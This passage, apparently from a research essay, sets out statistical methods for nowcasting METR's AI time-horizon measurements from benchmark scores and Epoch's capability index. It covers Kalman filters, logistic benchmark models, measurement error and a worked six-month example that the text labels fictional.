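| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 0.93 | 3.3 |

The filter should give the Opus 4.6 estimate much less weight than the Opus 4.5 estimate, because the error variance for Opus 4.6 is three times as large. This weighting is only approximate, because the error for Opus 4.6 is skewed upwards rather than normal. Its upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, while its lower limit is less than half the estimate.

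These intervals also combine errors shared across models with errors specific to each one. Every model attempts largely the same tasks, so if the suite is unusually easy for AI, all the horizons will be too long. Comparisons between models are therefore more accurate than their separate intervals suggest. A filter that treated the errors as independent would give too little weight to differences between models and become too confident about the overall level.

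Human completion times are another shared source of error. METR treats them as exact, although for 29% of the tasks it uses an expert's estimate because it has no valid human measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in these times. The intervals became 14% wider, which raises the error variance by about 30%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

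Most of this matters little for a nowcast of METR's next published figure. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the error is a constant in logarithms, and the measurement equation absorbs it. But a claim that a model can do a week's work could still be wrong by a factor of two. ErnestScribbler also identifies a possible bias that METR's public data can't rule out. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the error would grow with task length, which could change the doubling time.

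New task suites can cause similar problems. When METR moved to the January suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. No single correction can join the old series to the new one, because the slope changed as well as the level. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A nowcaster needs models that METR has tested on both suites to connect them, and in January METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

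### Whether equal steps in the horizon mean equal progress

A constant loading assumes that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian tested a closely related assumption, that tasks become harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they replaced log₂ t in METR's equation with f(log₂ t), where f is a smooth curve (a spline) that never falls and is the same for all the AI models.

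Their second version draws on item-response theory, which psychologists use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. It gives each task a hidden difficulty that depends on its human time, the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and a random difference of its own. They fitted each version on four-fifths of the task families and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every fifth had been used for testing. Both versions scored better on average than a straight-line baseline on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

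The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon through most of that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside its 95% intervals, but the estimates for the strongest models hardly change.

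After rescaling, the abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimated match METR's original log horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than they match the corrected horizons. METR's straight-line method seems to have produced a good scale of ability even where it gave the wrong number of minutes. A linear state-space model should therefore use METR's original log horizons or the abilities themselves, because the corrected horizons would jump across the flat stretch and a constant loading couldn't fit that jump.

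This holds only for the range of the old tasks, which ended at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the same line. If difficulty levelled off again between, say, 40 and 200 hours, the horizon could double several times with little gain in ability. The November suite extends into that range, so a nowcaster should repeat Nguyen and Fithian's analysis on the new suite before reusing an old loading.

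### Single benchmarks, indices and pretraining loss

The simplest indicator is one benchmark whose tasks resemble those in the target. For METR's horizon, that would be a benchmark of long software tasks. A nowcaster can see exactly what such a score measures and can check whether the tasks or marking have changed. But the benchmark is useful only for a short time, because scores soon approach the ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out a similar problem at the bottom of the scale, where a bad model and a much worse one can both score 0%. A benchmark's loading is therefore close to zero at both ends of the scale and largest in between, which conflicts with the assumption of a constant loading.

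An index such as the ECI lasts longer because new benchmarks can replace old ones. It also averages out errors specific to a single test. However, it can hide differences that matter for the target. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these scores:

| Model | Overall ECI | Software engineering ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

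With a positive loading, the overall index predicts a longer horizon for GPT-6 Astra, whose mathematics score is 170, than for Claude Fable 5.1, and the software index predicts the reverse. The software index looks like the better indicator because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, although it presumably uses fewer benchmarks. It also makes sense to keep the overall index and test whether it improves the predictions.

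Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. METR's older horizon tasks are also easy to check this way. An index of easily checked benchmarks may therefore predict the horizon well but provide little information about work that requires judgement, where METR found models weaker.

Pretraining loss is available earliest, because developers calculate it while training a model. It measures how much probability the model gives to the words that actually come next in held-out text. It can also be expressed as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Loss changes smoothly and has no test ceiling, so it could provide data for the period before anyone outside the company can run a benchmark. But companies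 seldom publish it, and values are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and adjusted for how each model divides text into tokens. It also doesn't reflect what a model learns in later training. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) disputes METR's reading of OpenAI's figures.

A software index and one or two unsaturated benchmarks seem the best starting point for an outside nowcaster. A developer could add its own pretraining loss.

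### Months at the frontier or models at release

Economic nowcasts can use the month as their unit of time because an economy exists in every month. An AI nowcast has to choose between months and models, but it can also use months if it tracks the frontier, meaning the best capability available in each calendar month. The transition equation then has a clear meaning, because this month's frontier starts from last month's and rises when a better model appears. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* plots such a series, using the longest horizon METR had measured up to each date across 26 models.

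Taking the maximum of noisy estimates biases the result upward. Suppose three models have the same true horizon, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The highest estimate will be 0.42 doublings too high on average, which makes the horizon look about a third longer than it is. The bias is smaller if the models share some of their error, but the series still can't fall after an estimate that was too high. The series can also be too low, because METR doesn't test every model.

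The alternative is a panel, in which each row is a model with its release date, its benchmark scores and, if METR has tested it, its horizon. The nowcaster treats each model's capability as fixed at release. Any model with both kinds of measurement, even one behind the frontier, helps to estimate the relationship between benchmark scores and horizon. The disadvantage is that the order of release is less informative, because capability doesn't carry over from one company's model to another company's later model. Without an added trend, the calculation is therefore close to an ordinary regression with missing values.

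The same model can get different scores under different test setups. On the same tasks, METR measured GPT-4o's time horizon as 9.2 minutes with its old testing software and 6.0 minutes with its new software. A panel should therefore record the software and settings used in each test.

The choice can change the answer considerably. Naam found that horizons converted from ECI scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon for the same model. Using the estimated frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) instead raised the ratio to 133. Part of the second gap may simply come from comparing the best model anywhere with a different model in use at OpenAI.

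A monthly frontier suits the question "How capable are the best public models this month?" The panel is better for "What would METR find if it tested this new model?" A nowcaster can combine them by using the panel to estimate the mapping and treating each model's capability as the frontier in its release month plus or minus a gap. High-access assessments fit neither arrangement well, since METR planned in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) to assess each company as a whole, not a single model.

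### Readings at one date instead of quarterly totals

Because a METR reading is a snapshot of one model, it doesn't need the triangular weights used for GDP. It depends only on the state in the month to which the nowcaster assigns that model:

log₂ Hₜ = a + λsₜ + eₜ

Here sₜ is the state, λ is the loading, a is a constant and eₜ is the measurement error. The state no longer needs to include four past values of the factor just to construct the target. The nowcaster could also work with changes between readings, but levels are more convenient because METR's readings come at irregular intervals.

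Weights are still necessary for measurements that cover a period. Anthropic's quarterly figure for merged code per day is an average over three months, and METR's estimate of the speed of progress since October 2025 depends on the average monthly change over that period.

Each reading also has two dates, the model's release and the reading's publication. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release and published its horizon in the same month, November 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro that month too, but METR didn't publish its horizon until 3 February 2026. The February figure should update the estimate for November, and the transition equation then carries the correction forward. Assigning it to February would make it look as if the frontier had not advanced.

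Only the missing data remains from the GDP problem. METR publishes a horizon once the model is public and it has an estimate it "can stand behind". Its old tasks were unreliable above 16 hours, so results were probably more likely to be missing for very capable models. A filter that skipped the gaps would then tend to underestimate the frontier. If METR has tested a model and can say only that its horizon exceeds 16 hours, the nowcaster should enter that as a lower limit. This would raise a nowcast of 12 hours substantially but barely change one of 60 hours.

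## Writing and estimating the equations for benchmark scores and evaluations

The model proposed here measures capability in doublings of METR's time horizon. A capability of 0 means a horizon of one hour, 1 means two hours and 3 means eight hours. Four equations connect the frontier, the individual models, their benchmark scores and METR's readings:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + d + wₜ

Cₘ = sₜ + gₘ, if model m came out in month t

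pₘᵢ = σ(αᵢ(Cₘ − Dᵢ))

yₘ = Cₘ + uₘ + eₘ

In the first equation, the frontier sₜ rises each month by a drift d plus a random shock wₜ. In the second, a model's capability Cₘ differs from the frontier by a gap gₘ. The third gives the model's expected score on benchmark i, as a share between 0 and 1. The last predicts yₘ, the base-2 logarithm of METR's measured horizon in hours. METR's measurement error is eₘ, and uₘ is the part of the horizon that the benchmarks don't share, like the part of GDP growth that monthly indicators miss. The shocks, gaps and errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero.

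### The frontier and the models

The first equation is a random walk with drift, so the best guess for next month is this month's frontier plus the drift, d. METR's latest doubling time implies a drift of 0.28 doublings a month. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on its own scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, its formula for converting capability to time horizons gives a drift of 0.24 doublings a month.

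If P is the variance of the current estimate, then after k months without any data it grows to:

P + kq² + k²v

Here q² is the variance of a monthly shock and v is the variance of the estimated drift. Shocks partly cancel, but an error in the drift repeats every month, so over a long gap it becomes the larger source of uncertainty.

The drift has not been constant. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 points a year for models without that ability. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, the rate similarly jumped from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. A simple way to allow for such changes is to let the drift follow its own slow random walk, dₜ = dₜ₋₁ + zₜ. Searching for sudden breaks is riskier because it can produce false positives. The *Rosetta Stone* team's procedure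 reported an acceleration, on average, in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

METR's readings don't determine the shape of the trend either. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four kinds of curve fit them equally well. The curves give quite different dates for reaching a time horizon of 125 years, but the choice of curve should matter much less across a gap of six months.

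Because gaps can be positive, sₜ is the level of a typical leading release, not the maximum. Small, cheap models need a negative average gap of their own. When a new model turns out better than expected, the filter divides the surprise between the frontier and that model's gap. Suppose the standard error of the frontier is 0.3 doublings and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model's capability were known exactly, the filter would attribute 0.09/(0.09 + 0.25), or 26%, of the surprise to the frontier, and later releases would show whether that was too little.

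The panel alternative replaces the first two equations with a regression:

Cₘ = a₀ + b × release month + developer effect + gₘ

A fixed trend line is easier to estimate than a random walk, but it can't adjust to recent releases. The choice makes little difference for a model with many benchmark scores. If the trend predicts the model's capability with a standard error of 0.7 doublings and the scores predict it with a standard error of 0.3, the trend gets 16% of the weight. The random walk is mainly useful for months with few scores and for questions about the frontier itself.

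### How scores depend on capability

The benchmark equation comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difficulty Dᵢ is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and the slope αᵢ sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. At 14 points a year, the frontier crosses that range in two and a half years on WeirdML and in eleven months on ARC-AGI. So a steeper benchmark separates similar models better but stops being useful sooner.

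*Rosetta Stone* fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Four-fifths of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. The paper estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, with a small penalty on large parameter values. The calculation takes a few seconds.

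Many sets of values fit equally well. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences Cₘ − Dᵢ unchanged, so the scores don't determine where zero is. As in the GDP model, they don't determine the size of a unit either, since for any number k:

kαᵢ(Cₘ/k − Dᵢ/k) = αᵢ(Cₘ − Dᵢ)

The team removed both ambiguities by fixing the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI's current version instead makes the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes multiply to one, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

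The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on this scale. Few models have done well on them, so most of their scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and *Rosetta Stone* says its method probably overestimates their difficulty. A nowcaster who uses an overestimated difficulty without correcting it will overestimate the capability of the first model that scores well.

### Using the time horizon to set the scale

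In the proposed model, the time horizon sets the scale of capability, as WinoGrande did before. The last equation has no constant, and capability has a loading of 1. Doubling every capability would therefore change the predicted horizons, and they would no longer fit METR's measurements. Mariano and Murasawa gave their factor the units of GDP in the same way.

For coding, it is easier to keep the WinoGrande constraints and write the last equation as:

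yₘ = a + λCₘ + uₘ + eₘ

Afterwards, each capability in doublings is a + λCₘ, each difficulty is a + λDᵢ, and each slope is αᵢ/λ. The two versions make identical predictions. The *Rosetta Stone* formula corresponds to λ = 5.32 and a = −12.5 for horizons in hours. It predicts a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65. For a model whose capability equals WinoGrande's difficulty, it predicts 0.6 seconds, which shows that the formula is unreliable far from the models used to fit it.

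The model must use METR's results only once. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks behind the current ECI, including METR Time Horizons. A nowcaster who uses the published ECI to predict METR's horizon is therefore predicting the horizon partly from itself, at least for models METR has already tested. Refitting the index without that benchmark avoids this.

### Floors, ceilings and sampling noise

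The logistic curve runs from 0% to 100%, but many benchmarks don't. Random guessing gets 25% on questions with four options, and errors in the answer key keep even a perfect model below 100%. If cᵢ is the guessing score and kᵢ the highest achievable score, the expected raw score is:

cᵢ + (kᵢ − cᵢ) × σ(αᵢ(Cₘ − Dᵢ))

Epoch AI makes the equivalent correction by rescaling scores in advance. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the questions in its first three tiers. The highest achievable score was therefore 57%, so a raw score of 40% is rescaled to 70%.

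A score also varies by chance because the test has a limited number of questions. With n questions and an expected score of p, the score's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5 percentage points when n = 100 and p = 50%. Near that expected score, each extra ECI point adds 5.25 percentage points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, so one standard deviation is equivalent to about one ECI point.

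The usual error bars put the observed score into this formula in place of p. An AI model that answers 30 out of 30 questions correctly then gets an error bar of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that such error bars are usually much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. It is better to enter the number of correct answers into the state-space model and use a binomial distribution, which describes how many successes to expect in n attempts when each succeeds with probability p.

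Sampling error alone understates the real scatter, because models have particular strengths and testers use different settings. Epoch AI estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, starting from an assumed typical standard deviation of about 10 percentage points at a score of 50%. A test of 25 independent questions would have as much sampling error, so under this assumption a benchmark with 1,000 questions gives a nowcaster little more information than one with 200. A beta-binomial distribution allows for both sampling error and this extra variation. It first draws the model's success rate on the benchmark from a range around p, then draws the number of correct answers.

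Noise matters more near a benchmark's ceiling, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's fourth tier implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% implies 176 ± 4. These estimates use the same noise at every score, although, according to the post, scores scatter less near the extremes. If noise is instead proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the score, as Epoch AI assumes, the error at 95% would be about 1.7 points.

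### The Bayesian ECI and perfect scores

Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian method in November 2026 to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly (Barry, with Emilia Álvarez, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The error bars in the *Rosetta Stone* paper showed how far a value could move before the fit became 5% worse, so they did not give probabilities. The new method starts with a broad range of possible values and uses the scores to produce thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Under the method's assumptions, the probability that one AI model is more capable than another is the share of sets in which its capability is higher.

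The published intervals describe each model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no uncertainty because they define the scale. If a nowcast used these intervals as ordinary measurement errors, its filter would treat GPT-5's capability as perfectly known. Using the benchmark scores instead avoids this problem.

Epoch AI assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so it first lowers scores above 99.9% to 99.9% and raises scores below 0.1% to 0.1%. Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index.

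A calculation for a single benchmark shows why it can. The calculation uses ARC-AGI's slope, a noise level of 10 percentage points and a model that answers every question correctly. The table gives the capability that makes the clipped score most probable.

| Replacement for a score of 100% | Best-fitting capability, ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty |
|---|---|
| 99% | 17 |
| 99.9% | 21 |
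| 99.99% | 23 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year, and it comes entirely from an arbitrary setting. In the full index, a model's other scores would reduce the effect. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. But a new model that scores almost perfectly on the older benchmarks may then get no ECI until testers have run enough harder ones.

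Using the number of correct answers removes the need to clip. The probability of getting 200 out of 200 is 13% for a model with a true success rate of 99%, 82% at 99.9% and 98% at 99.99%. A perfect score is therefore evidence against 99% but barely distinguishes 99.9% from 99.99%, so it sets only a lower limit on capability.

### Lower limits and verdicts

METR's own readings can also be lower limits. Suppose METR reports only that a model's horizon is above L. The probability of that report is:

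Φ((Cₘ + uₘ − L)/r)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the standard error of the test. Suppose the nowcast of the horizon has a standard error of 1 doubling, r is 0.5 doublings, and METR reports "at least 16 hours". This report raises a nowcast of 12 hours to about 23 hours, but raises one of 60 hours only to about 64 hours.

Some ordinary readings have lopsided errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, standard errors of about 0.6 doublings below the estimate and 1.25 above it describe the reading better than a single standard error of 0.93.

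A threshold verdict uses the same formula, with the threshold K in place of L, but K is usually unknown. If a developer has judged every model so far to be below its threshold, the verdicts show only that K is probably higher than those models' capabilities. The nowcaster has to assume how much higher until a model crosses the threshold. Verdicts such as "we cannot rule it out" need two thresholds for each developer, one where the developer stops being confident that a model is safe and a higher one where it becomes confident that the model is dangerous. A verdict about biological weapons also needs its own measurement equation, because there is no reason to expect that ability to rise one for one with METR's horizon.

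### Different test setups and related benchmarks

A model's score depends on the software around it, the time it may spend reasoning and the number of attempts. The equations can allow for this by adding a setup effect to Cₘ. For GPT-4o, METR's change of testing software had an effect of −0.62 doublings. Estimating such an effect requires testing some models in both setups.

Epoch AI instead takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This is reasonable, but a model tested in ten settings has had more chances of a lucky result than one tested in two, so a nowcaster who has the separate results should keep them. For Anthropic's internal index, outsiders don't even have the combined scores as numbers, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to read them off a plot.

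The equations also treat the errors on different benchmarks as independent, which they aren't. In the *Rosetta Stone* results, some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Adding a second programming benchmark would partly count the same strength again. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight without adding information.

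One remedy is to give each model an extra effect for each subject and let the programming effect enter METR's equation too. Programming scores would then help estimate uₘ, which general scores can't. But the extra effects make the statistical model harder to estimate. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives every model four capabilities instead of one. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved the estimated dates at which AI overtakes various groups of people by a few months to years.

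### When a Kalman filter is enough

The ordinary Kalman filter needs straight-line relations, and the logistic curve is not straight. An extended Kalman filter replaces the curve with its tangent at the current estimate. The loading is then the slope of that tangent:

h = αᵢp(1 − p)

Suppose a model has an estimated ECI of 150, with a standard error of 4, and then scores 80% on ARC-AGI. The equation predicted 72%. With a noise level of 10 percentage points at a score of 50%, the steps are:

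- The loading h is 0.21 × 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.042. One more ECI point adds 4.2 percentage points to the expected score.
- The error variance R of the score is 0.008.
- The gain is hP/(h²P + R), with P = 16, which comes to 18.6 ECI points for each unit of score.
- The surprise of 0.076 raises the estimate by 1.4 points, to 151.4, and the standard error falls to 1.9.

The tangent is only an approximation, because the true loading changes with the model's ECI. On ARC-AGI, it falls from 5.2 percentage points per ECI point at an ECI of 146 to 2.5 at 154. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, it falls only from 2.0 to 1.8. A reasonable rule of thumb is to trust the tangent when the slope times the standard error is below about 0.5 and the scores lie between 10% and 90%. The product here is 0.84 for ARC-AGI and 0.32 for WeirdML.

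The filter also takes the slopes, difficulties and variances as known. This is acceptable for a weekly update if the nowcaster has estimated them from plenty of data. Bayesian simulation is better when those values are uncertain, or when the data include perfect scores, lower limits, verdicts or lopsided errors. It estimates all the unknowns together and uses a separate probability formula for each kind of reading.

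Simulation takes more care to run because capabilities, difficulties and slopes are strongly correlated. For example, a high score can mean a capable model or an easy benchmark. Epoch AI runs its simulations in the statistical software PyMC. With the default settings, it needed about 12,000 draws in each of four separate runs, or chains. It now measures the correlations in a short pilot fit first, and then needs only 1,000 draws per chain. It also requires the chains to agree closely before it accepts a result.

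A nowcaster can combine the two methods by repeating the simulation whenever METR publishes a reading and using the filter between readings. Running the filter with several hundred of the simulated parameter sets, instead of only their averages, carries parameter uncertainty into the nowcast.

### Whether the scale measures equal amounts of progress

A more basic objection to the index is that the distances between models depend on the choice of curve. If three models score 50%, 88% and 99% on the same benchmark, the logistic curve makes the gap between the second and third 31% larger than the gap between the first and second. With a cumulative normal curve, another standard choice, the two gaps are almost equal. Both curves rank the models in the same order, and a sparse set of scores may not show which one is right.

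Using many benchmarks helps only if their curves all have the same shape, and there is no strong reason why the curves for chess puzzles and programming tasks should. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models. Benchmark designers also write tests with current models in mind, so a change in how they write tests could look like a change in the speed of AI progress.

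Tying the scale to METR's horizon partly addresses this. One unit means one doubling of a quantity METR measures, so its measurements can contradict the model's predictions. If the index stretches some distances and shrinks others, a plot of log horizons against capability will bend, and the nowcaster can replace the straight line with a curve. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that it may revisit the index's reference values of 130 and 150, but new values would only change a and λ, not the predicted horizons.

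However, equal numbers of doublings in the horizon are not equal amounts of ability, given the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. METR and the benchmark designers also build their tests for the same generation of models, so agreement between the two could partly reflect shared design habits. The newest models are beyond the longest horizon METR can measure reliably. There are no readings there to show whether the curve bends, so distances again depend on which curve is chosen.

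To predict METR's next figure, the model needs a stable relation between scores and horizons, but its state doesn't have to measure intelligence in a true unit. The objection matters more when someone uses the state to claim that AI progress has doubled in speed.

### How many parameters the readings have to support

With the *Rosetta Stone* data, a constant drift and a single state, the count is as follows.

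| Quantities to estimate | Number | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of the models | 179 | 1,324 benchmark scores |
| Difficulty, slope and noise of each benchmark, less two fixed values | 112 | The same scores |
| Frontier's starting level, drift, shock variance and gap variance | 4 | Capabilities and release dates |
| Constant a, loading λ and variance of uₘ | 3 | METR's readings |
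| Change of level and slope between two METR suites | 2 | Models tested on both suites |

The benchmark data include about four and a half scores for each capability or benchmark parameter. Nguyen and Fithian had horizon measurements for 26 AI models on one set of tasks, or nearly nine for each of the three parameters that link scores to horizons. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 models when it changed task suites in January, and the November suite requires two more adjustments.

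The horizon cannot be regressed on all 38 benchmarks at once, because there would be more coefficients than readings. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, 20 of the benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's results. Compressing the scores into one capability estimate first makes the problem manageable.

Twenty-six readings are enough to estimate a straight line, but not very precisely at the frontier, where a nowcaster needs it. If the horizons scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, the line's standard error is 0.14 doublings for a model of average capability and 0.31 for a model two standard deviations above average, as a new frontier model might be. Estimating separate lines for reasoning models and earlier ones would leave about 13 readings for each and raise the error to 0.43 for a model equally far above its group's average.

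## A worked nowcast over six months

The readings in this example are fictional, and the parameters are round numbers. An evaluation has just put the frontier time horizon at 10 hours, and the next one is six months away, about as long as METR's gap in 2026. Until then, the nowcaster gets one benchmark reading a month, which the mapping has already converted into hours. To keep the arithmetic short, the example treats the drift as known and ignores the gaps between individual models.

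The state is the natural logarithm of the horizon in hours, so the starting horizon of 10 hours is a state of ln 10, or 2.30. Doubling the horizon adds 0.69 to the state. A small change in the state is roughly the percentage change in the horizon, so a rise of 0.05 means the horizon grew by about 5%.

| Parameter | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first evaluation | 0.04 | 95% interval from 6.8 to 14.8 hours |
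| Drift per month | 0.19 | Growth of 21% a month |
| Variance of the monthly shock | 0.01 | Typical shock of about 10% |
| Error variance of a cheap reading | 0.25 | Typical error of a factor of 1.65 |

The monthly drift of 0.19 matches METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, since ln 2 divided by 3.6 is 0.19. An error variance of 0.25 gives a standard deviation of 0.5, or about 0.7 doublings, around the mapping.

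The first evaluation in this example is more precise than METR's evaluations of recent frontier models. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that "we mean those error bars". That interval implies a variance of 0.38. A week later METR introduced a larger suite with more than twice as many long tasks, and the variance for the same model fell to 0.14, which is still more than three times the variance assumed for the first evaluation here.

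The variance of the monthly shock is the hardest parameter to check against real data. METR's estimate more than doubled in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If both estimates were exact, the part of the rise that the drift doesn't explain would be a shock of about two standard deviations. But if the measurement errors in the two estimates are independent, their combined standard deviation is about 0.74, more than twice the unexplained part of the rise, so there may have been no unusual shock.

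### Months 1 and 2

The calculation for month 1 has five steps:

- The predicted state is 2.30 + 0.19 = 2.49, a horizon of 12.1 hours. Its variance is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.
- The cheap reading is 16 hours, or 2.77 in logarithms. The surprise is 2.77 − 2.49 = 0.28.
- The gain is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25) = 0.167.
- The updated state is 2.49 + 0.167 × 0.28 = 2.54, a horizon of 12.7 hours.
- The updated variance is 0.05 × (1 − 0.167) = 0.0417.

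In month 2, the predicted state is 2.54 + 0.19 = 2.73, or 15.3 hours, with a variance of 0.0517. The benchmark reading is only 10 hours, so the surprise is 2.30 − 2.73 = −0.43. The gain is 0.0517/0.3017 = 0.171, which lowers the estimate by 0.07 to 2.66, or 14.2 hours, with a variance of 0.0428. The nowcast still rises from month 1 to month 2 because the expected growth is larger than the downward correction.

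The remaining months follow the same steps.

| Month | Predicted horizon, hours | Cheap reading, hours | Gain | Updated horizon, hours | Updated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.2 | 25 | 0.174 | 18.4 | 0.0436 |
| 4 | 22.2 | 20 | 0.177 | 21.8 | 0.0441 |
| 5 | 26.4 | 50 | 0.178 | 29.6 | 0.0445 |
| 6 | 35.7 | 30 | 0.179 | 34.6 | 0.0447 |

No single reading moves the nowcast much. In month 5 the reading is almost double the prediction, but the estimate rises by only 12%. Together, though, the six readings have 68% of the weight in the final nowcast, and the original evaluation has the other 32%.

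### What the cheap readings add

Without the readings, the nowcaster would extend the trend from 10 hours to 31.3 hours over the six months. The variance would grow by 0.01 a month, from 0.04 to 0.10, for a standard deviation of 0.32. With the readings, the variance after six months is about 0.045, the same as the trend line's two weeks after the evaluation, and the standard deviation is 0.21. The 95% interval narrows from 17–58 hours to 23–52 hours.

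The readings also reduce the error from a wrong drift. If the horizon actually grows by 0.14 a month instead of the assumed 0.19, the trend line is too high by 0.30, or 35%, after six months. The nowcast is too high by only 0.16, or 17%, because each reading corrects part of the error.

But the precision depends on the errors in the readings being independent from month to month. They may not be, because testers run many of the same benchmarks every month. If half of the error variance came from a constant offset, the nowcast's true variance would be about 0.092, although the filter would still give 0.045. The readings would then have improved very little on the trend line's 0.10.

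The filter can't detect this from the readings because, in the equations Mariano and Murasawa use, the gain and the variance depend only on the parameters and on which measurements are available. A nowcaster could fill in the last column of the table before seeing any readings. If METR never ran another evaluation, the reported variance would level off at 0.0452, so the nowcast would look almost as precise after five years as after six months.

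### A new training method raises the cheap readings

Now suppose that, just after the first evaluation, developers adopt a training method that improves benchmark scores but not performance on METR's tasks, such as training on problems that resemble the benchmark questions. Every benchmark reading rises by 0.5 on the natural-log scale, which multiplies the horizon in hours by 1.65, while the true horizon follows the same path as before. The month 1 reading rises from 16 hours to 26 hours.

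Each month, the filter adds part of the shift to the nowcast. In month 1 the extra error in the nowcast is 0.167 × 0.5 = 0.083. In month 2 the filter keeps 0.829 of that error and adds 0.171 × 0.5, for a total of 0.155. The error then grows to 0.21, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.34 in months 3 to 6. By month 6 the nowcast is 48.7 hours instead of 34.6, which is 41% too high, but the reported variance is still 0.045.

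In this case the nowcaster would have done better to ignore the readings. The nowcast's root-mean-square error, which counts both bias and random error, is now 0.40, against 0.32 for the trend line. The two errors would be equal if the shift were about two-thirds as large.

Watching the monthly surprises more closely would not solve the problem. The shift adds 0.9 standard deviations to the surprise in month 1, but only 0.3 by month 6, because the nowcast has moved towards the inflated readings. A real jump of 0.5 in capability would produce exactly the same readings, so the nowcaster cannot distinguish it from the shift using benchmark scores alone. The nowcast would again be 48.7 hours, but its capability estimate would be 0.16 too low instead of 0.34 too high.

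### Whether a new evaluation would reveal the shift

An evaluation at the end of month 6 can distinguish between the two explanations only if its result is far enough from the nowcast. Suppose its variance is 0.04, the same as the first evaluation's. Under the model, the difference between the evaluation and the nowcast then has a variance of 0.0447 + 0.04, or about 0.085, and a standard deviation of 0.29. The error of 0.34 is therefore only about 1.2 standard deviations.

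With a nowcast of 48.7 hours, the filter's 95% prediction interval for the evaluation result runs from 28 to 86 hours. If the true horizon is 34.6 hours, an evaluation that measured it exactly would fall inside that interval. With random error, the result has a 22% chance of falling outside, compared with 5% when nothing has shifted. So the evaluation would probably not reveal a shift that had inflated the nowcast by 41%.

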